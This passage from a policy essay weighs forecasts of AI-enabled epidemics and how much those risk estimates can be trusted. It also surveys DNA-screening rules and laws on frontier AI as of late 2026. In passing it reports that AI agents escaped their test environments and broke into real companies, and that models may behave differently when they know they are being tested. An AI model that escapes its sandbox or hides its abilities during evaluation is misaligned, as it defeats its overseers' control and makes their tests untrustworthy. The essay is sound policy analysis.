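Forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Within a single group, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction differed by a factor of up to 100 billion. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the answer format affected the tournament less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had considered views. The experts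 may also have been unusual, because about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of a narrower question. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had gained particular abilities. The table compares the experts' median answers with Righetti's estimates and those of the eleven reviewers who checked them.

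| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Before | With the assumed AI | With safeguards too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | not reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Righetti: lone attackers only | 0.15% | 1.0% | not reported |
| Reviewers of Righetti: lone attackers only | 0.1% | 0.6% | not reported |

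If these annual chances stayed the same for fifty years, 0.3% would add up to about 14%, 1.25% to 47%, and 0.4% to 18%. So if the experts are right, the safeguards would be worth a great deal. Companies would have to keep the strongest models closed and make their protections harder to get round, and DNA suppliers would have to screen customers and orders. Keeping the strongest models closed already looks difficult, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

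AI has also met the condition in the table's first row. Most participants expected it to match the top team of virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. That reading is probably too literal, because they seem to have assumed that a model with such a score would help greatly in practice, and the Boston laboratory trial later that year found no clear benefit for novices. They might well have given a lower figure if they had known both results.

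These forecasts are hard to check, because nobody can observe the same year with and without the new AI. AI may eventually make better conditional forecasts, since it now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### Underestimating AI is not underestimating harm

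Forecasters have repeatedly expected too little of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

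Todd scored predictions about AI's capabilities, use and revenue, not about harm, so the results don't show that forecasters also underestimated the danger. Forecasters can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about its effects, which depend on other factors too. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right even though AI improved much faster than they expected. Better AI can also strengthen defences against harm.

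The institute's own check supports this caution. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, and experts had given it 8.6%. But the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

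The mistakes do affect timing. Someone who expected an ability to arrive in the 2030s and make epidemics more likely should now worry sooner, and governments that planned around that date have less time to prepare.

### Are the numbers worth having?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They consider three possible bases for an estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what people will do with AI. The third basis is personal judgement, and they think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

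Forecasters also cannot prove their skill at judging very rare events, because years without a catastrophe are consistent with almost any low estimate. A question precise enough to score may also fail to measure what matters. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting question about when machines will reach "parity" with human intelligence. The question defined parity by performance in examinations, so the forecasters' estimate of a 95% chance by 2040 is little help in predicting how AI will affect society.

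Some of these numbers are very sensitive to their assumptions. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extended a pattern from past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If the pattern holds, roughly 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is also one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the yearly chance of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. They rightly call this extrapolation "naive". Changing the pattern's exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 would make the answer about nine times larger or smaller, respectively. No past attack killed close to a million people, so we can't tell from the data whether the pattern holds for attacks that kill billions.

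Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to distrust precise probabilities of extinction. Their objection is weaker against the epidemic estimates, because researchers can test parts of the chain, such as how many graduates succeed in a laboratory. A government that refuses to use numbers is still making a judgement about risk. If it lets a company release a powerful open-weight biological model, it has in effect decided that the danger is acceptable. Doubt about the size of the risk also makes it harder to be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good.

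Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience through measures such as disease surveillance, which don't require a precise estimate of the danger because they would be useful even if nobody ever misused AI. This argument is not enough to justify measures that are costly or restrict people's freedom, because whether those are worthwhile depends on how large the danger is.

### The precautionary reply and the evidence dilemma

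Under a precautionary approach, poor evidence is a reason for more care. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give only a very broad range. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurs, with a margin of safety for the uncertainty. Engineers leave a similar margin when they design a bridge to carry several times the heaviest load they expect.

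To use invented figures, suppose a regulator would tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from a model. If its best estimate were 1 in 5,000 but the true risk could easily be ten times higher, at 1 in 500, a regulator applying a margin of safety would refuse permission until the developer added protections or produced better evidence. This gives the developer, who knows most about the model, a reason to reduce the uncertainty.

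The weakness of precaution is that restrictions carry risks too. Withholding a biological model could delay a vaccine, and withholding a cybersecurity model could leave security flaws in hospital systems that it would have found. A regulator who applies a margin of safety to the dangers of releasing a model, but not to those of delaying it, can make the public less safe. Precaution is most convincing when only a mistaken release would be permanent. A government that was too cautious this year can approve a model next year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The comparison is less clear when people die because of a delay, or when a temporary rule becomes hard to repeal.

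In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the problem of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may have no protection when AI causes harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. Kapoor and Kasirzadeh were among its writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people with very different views of the danger worked on it. They may have been able to work together partly because the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

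The report is an example of the dilemma. It appeared in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025, too early to include the laboratory trial's results or the disclosures that AI agents had broken into real companies. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. For this reason, and because models change while researchers are studying them, waiting will not necessarily produce clear evidence.

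Governments can make the dilemma less severe by choosing measures that are easy to reverse and that produce evidence. For instance, a law that required repeated laboratory trials and expired after three years would do little harm if the danger proved small, and the results would help legislators decide whether to renew it. Such a law would do nothing by itself to stop an attack in the meantime, so it suits uncertain risks better than those for which strong evidence already exists.

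### Can enormous stakes justify anything?

Expected loss has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics say the argument about AI works the same way, because anyone can justify any policy by positing a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely.

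Whether the comparison with the mugger is fair depends on the probability. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Among people alive today, that comes to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, a third as many as on the roads. The experts' estimate of 3% gives more than 3 million. Neither result depends on counting an astronomical number of future people, so the comparison fails on these estimates. If the true chance were a million times lower than the superforecasters thought, there would be less than one expected death a year. Only the value of future generations could then justify large sacrifices, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist have lost anything.

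A large risk doesn't justify a measure that fails to reduce it. A programme that cost $1 billion a year and lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe killing 800 million people by one in a million would save 800 expected lives a year, at $1.25 million each. That is well below the roughly $13 million that American regulators will accept as the cost of preventing one death. If the programme lowered the chance by only one in a billion, each expected life would cost $1.25 billion. The case for it therefore depends on evidence that it works, for example that screening DNA orders catches most of the dangerous ones.

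Opponents of restrictions can make the mugger's argument too, by claiming a tiny chance that a delayed AI would have saved civilisation from an asteroid or a natural plague. When both sides multiply tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes, the result depends on who imagines the larger number. Legislators can reasonably ignore such arguments from either side until somebody describes how the harm would happen and names an observation that would make it seem less likely.

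## Are institutions keeping pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions can manage the risks of AI is easier to check than a probability of extinction, because it can be compared with the dates of laws and the size of budgets. By December 2026, companies and governments had done much more to manage these risks than they had two years earlier. But most of the binding rules were new, narrow or not yet in force, and AI had become better and cheaper in the meantime.

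### What companies do voluntarily

Besides refusing requests and closing accounts, a company can keep certain abilities from the public. Anthropic, for example, does not offer protein design and other research biology to general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

It is hard to say how well these safeguards work. The banned biologist regained access to Claude, and the Yemeni rocket group's tools ran without it, which suggests that closing an account delays capable people more than it stops them. Refusals may have deterred many less determined people, but those who give up leave little evidence.

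The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. When developers of closed models withhold an ability, defenders therefore gain a few months, unless developers of open-weight models withhold it too. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It is encouraging that a company gave up some performance to limit misuse, but the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot published the model's files on 4 November.

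The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. This helps defenders too, since a small council that could never pay for a security team may soon be able to afford an AI agent that checks its software. But many rules apply only to large companies, and as costs fall, organisations too small for those rules can reach the same abilities.

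### Screening orders for DNA

Controlling access to materials matters more as knowledge spreads. LLMs can already give "meaningful technical guidance" on engineering pathogens, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The Boston laboratory trial suggests that most novices would still fail, and even skilled people need the DNA to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

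A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an employee reviews the order and can question the customer, refuse the sale or tell the authorities. Specialists have publicly described several weaknesses in this system, and new rules and proposals are meant to fix them.

For years, screening of nucleic acid synthesis was voluntary. Large suppliers agreed on common checks, and the US health department issued non-binding guidance in 2010. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Fourteen of those 18 were bills, letters, reports, announcements and similar actions, so the count reflects attention to screening more than protection.

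On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, the White House issued a much stronger policy on screening DNA orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

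Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is not sure NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy also leaves out private buyers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may find it simplest to screen all buyers, but the policy does not require it.

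Congress could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and the House has a bill of its own. Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Rule on screening | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Must use certified suppliers | Policy issued; full effect in October 2027 |
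| United States, all buyers | Commerce Department would write binding rules for suppliers | Bills before Congress |
| California | Law on DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
| European Union | Every seller would have to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| Britain | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary; ministers are considering a law |
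| New Zealand | Screening would be compulsory | Bill stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China and India | No national rule | Some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

The European, New Zealand, Chinese and Indian entries come from Mehta and Hopkins, and The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports the British ministers' plans. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records the Californian law. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reports that the governor approved it on the day it was filed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) describes a version from May that would have made manufacturers follow the 2024 federal framework. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law, so a federal standard that a state borrows can quickly go out of date.

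None of these large markets yet makes every supplier screen every customer. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and most of the biggest companies do screen. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a US law covering every sale to them would also bind foreign suppliers who want their business. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That makes the bills in Congress more valuable than most national laws, although they would not reach the other half of orders.

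### Two plans for biology

In August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) set out a much broader programme in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They argue that attackers have less reason to release a disease if they expect the target country to detect it quickly, trace its source and recover. This should work better on a state with something to gain than on a doomsday cult like Aum Shinrikyo. But the same preparations would also limit the damage from a natural outbreak or an attack that nobody could deter.

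The Belfer programme would require DNA screening regardless of who funds the research, and would make developers test advanced models for biological risks before release. A federal office would oversee access to the most sensitive biological data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want a national monitoring network with its own trust fund, a reserve of companies ready to make vaccines and drugs, and an authority that could start clinical trials quickly in an emergency. Most of this would require Congress to pass laws or provide money.

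RAND published nine measures of its own that month. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. In December, another RAND report, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to particular advances in AI. It proposes "if-then" rules, which link a hazardous ability to a response that officials have prepared in advance.

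This is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Politicians could argue about the threshold while the danger was still hypothetical, then act as soon as a tool crossed it. The rule would fail if nobody tested the tool in time, or if its makers had already released it for anyone to download.

The US government has also revised its rules on high-risk laboratory work, which bear on accidents like the one that probably caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, who says that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable for how they assess the rest. The policy was due in September 2025 but came out in July 2026.

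### Laws on AI companies

Until 2026 few laws anywhere dealt specifically with the most powerful models. There are now several:

| Measure | What it does | In force? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Yes, but voluntary | Misuse |
| US export controls | Let the Commerce Department make a company withdraw a model | Yes; used in June 2026 | Misuse |
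| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | Would create a regulator that could block dangerous models | No | Misuse and accidents |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Misuse and accidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Misuse and accidents |
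| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Misuse and accidents |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers | Powers since 2 August 2026 | Misuse, accidents and some manipulation |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Would commit countries to human control of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | No | Accidents |

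Current measures on powerful AI barely address misinformation. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models calls for developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but the American measures mainly cover physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control. Putting those dangers ahead of misinformation is probably right for anyone worried about civilisation, but it leaves the owner of a popular chatbot largely free to tilt its political answers.

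The US executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic in the same month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. The US government can therefore act far more quickly than its critics assumed, but outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat all companies alike.

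Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress. All of them would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The liability rule would have put pressure on developers that was missing in the 2026 test incidents. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the rate Epoch AI measured, the cost of a given ability would fall about 47-fold in that time.

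**The states.** California's law, which requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, was already in force when AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026. It did not prevent the break-ins, but a law of that kind could hardly have done so. A reporting deadline also does little until somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find its earliest one. Illinois's independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first that any state has required, may be more useful because an auditor can check whether a company would notice an incident.

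New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does, but only if the reports reach the public.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first serious test of this power may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that got out of their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe's strongest AI law does not cover the most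 serious kind of AI accident that has happened so far.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and wants to negotiate it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, and Britain does not yet have either. A promise to disclose incidents may also be hard to enforce. Countries already have to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a potential international health emergency, but the WHO cannot punish a government that fails to do so.

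### What COVID-19 showed

That reporting rule failed during COVID-19. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that the virus had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before China reported it to the WHO on 31 December 2019. It seems to have been spreading in several US cities by late January 2020, weeks before health authorities acted. Regulators had authorised only one test, from the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and contamination during manufacturing made its results unreliable. University and commercial laboratories could have run their own tests, but the rules stopped them from using these on patients until late February.

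South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on the same day as the United States. It had an emergency procedure for approving tests, and it quickly began testing through private laboratories, hospitals and drive-through centres. It contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. Both countries had the technology, so the difference was mainly in law and preparation. If cases double every week, a government that responds three weeks late faces eight times as many.

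BioWatch, the main American system for detecting a biological attack, was no help. Its air samplers, about 600 of them in more than 30 places, test for known biological weapons and not for a new disease that spreads from person to person. Sewage was much more informative. Researchers found traces of the virus in wastewater four to seven days before cases rose. If cases doubled every week, a government that acted on that warning would face between a third and a half fewer cases than one that waited until cases rose.

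Societies were better at recovering from COVID-19 than at detecting it. Companies developed vaccines faster than ever before, and no major state collapsed. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the world lost about $13.8 trillion in output by the end of 2024. That loss alone puts the pandemic above the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, whichever death toll is right. COVID-19 was also far less deadly than the engineered diseases that people fear. If workers are too afraid of a deadlier disease to leave home, they can't keep a power grid or a vaccine factory running for long.

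Funding has only partly kept pace. Between 2021 and 2024 the US government spent about $500 million on a wastewater network that covered about 47% of the population. The network mostly tests for particular known diseases, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the country still has no system that gives a continuous, real-time picture of biological threats. In August 2025 the US health department said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines were the quickest type to develop in 2020. Mehta and Hopkins say that cuts to the department's staff and budget have also stalled important biosecurity work. At a workshop in April 2026, many experts considered America more vulnerable to biological threats than ever, according to CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

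Britain has moved the other way. In a July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), UK government ministers wrote that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register. In October the government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defences against disease, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It is too early to know what the laboratory will achieve. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening is only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whether its cause was an attack, an accident or nature.

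### The costs of control and the costs of delay

Stronger controls can mean more surveillance, but how much depends on where governments apply them. A rule on DNA suppliers affects laboratories and companies that buy genetic material, and most of them already tell the supplier who they are. A rule requiring AI companies to search every conversation for signs of terrorism would affect more than a billion people, nearly all of them innocent. Wastewater monitoring covers whole cities without identifying anyone. Even so, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues avoid the word "biosurveillance" because so many people mistrust it.

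Controls can also concentrate power. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench large suppliers, which can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest compensating companies for the cost. The problem is more serious for AI, where licensing could restrict the most powerful systems to a few companies, and a government that grants licences in secret could favour its friends. The export-control episode makes this fear more reasonable than it was a year earlier. Published standards and a right to appeal would reduce the danger while preserving the government's power to stop a release.

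Restricting data may also slow science. Biologists share most of their data freely, and this openness has helped them find drugs and vaccines. Guerra proposes keeping most data open and restricting only the datasets that would be most useful for making a weapon. This seems reasonable if a university student in a poor country can get permission to use them as easily as a researcher at Harvard.

The harm from delay is easier to overlook. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards to cut the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points. Each year without the safeguards would mean at least 850 more expected deaths. Valuing each prevented death at $13 million would justify spending about $11 billion a year, far more than any of the budgets above. AI did not come close to that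 threshold in the Boston trial, so delay probably does less harm at present. But the American screening policy will have taken well over two years to go from executive order to full effect, so a government that starts only when AI reaches the threshold will be late.

These figures support modest burdens on a small number of businesses, but fall far short of justifying the constant surveillance of everyone that Bostrom considers as a last resort. The case for moving quickly is therefore strongest for DNA screening, disease monitoring and independent tests of AI models. It is much weaker for broad licensing, which restricts freedom more and which open-weight models may undermine.

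### What would count as success

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is support several of the same measures. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (Suleyman) signed an open letter calling for compulsory DNA screening. American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists and former White House officials as supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour screening, and they agree with the AI Futures Project on incident reporting. Nobody in the debate objects to finding outbreaks sooner. The remaining disagreement is mostly about licences and limits on open-weight models.

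*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's 2030 targets for DNA screening. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. These targets are demanding for four years, given how few suppliers visibly screen now, but they would still leave up to a fifth of companies without such screening, which is too many if a single careless supplier is enough for a catastrophe.

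AI companies have no comparable targets. A fair target would require a developer to discover its own serious incidents within days, before the victims do, and outside auditors to confirm that it has not missed others. To test their response to disease, governments could run unannounced exercises with harmless samples and measure the time from the first sample to a decision. If that time fell from weeks to days, and laboratories could approve and run a new test within a week, the failures of early 2020 would be much less likely to recur.

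Failure would also be easy to recognise. NIST could reach October 2027 without having tested any screening software because Congress did not fund the work. The European investigators could find that the law does not cover tests, and governments might leave it unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to accept that institutions capable of managing the risks were not doing so, even if no attack had happened. If the dates are met and the tests go well, Suleyman and others who doubt that states can contain these technologies should become more hopeful, at least about biology.
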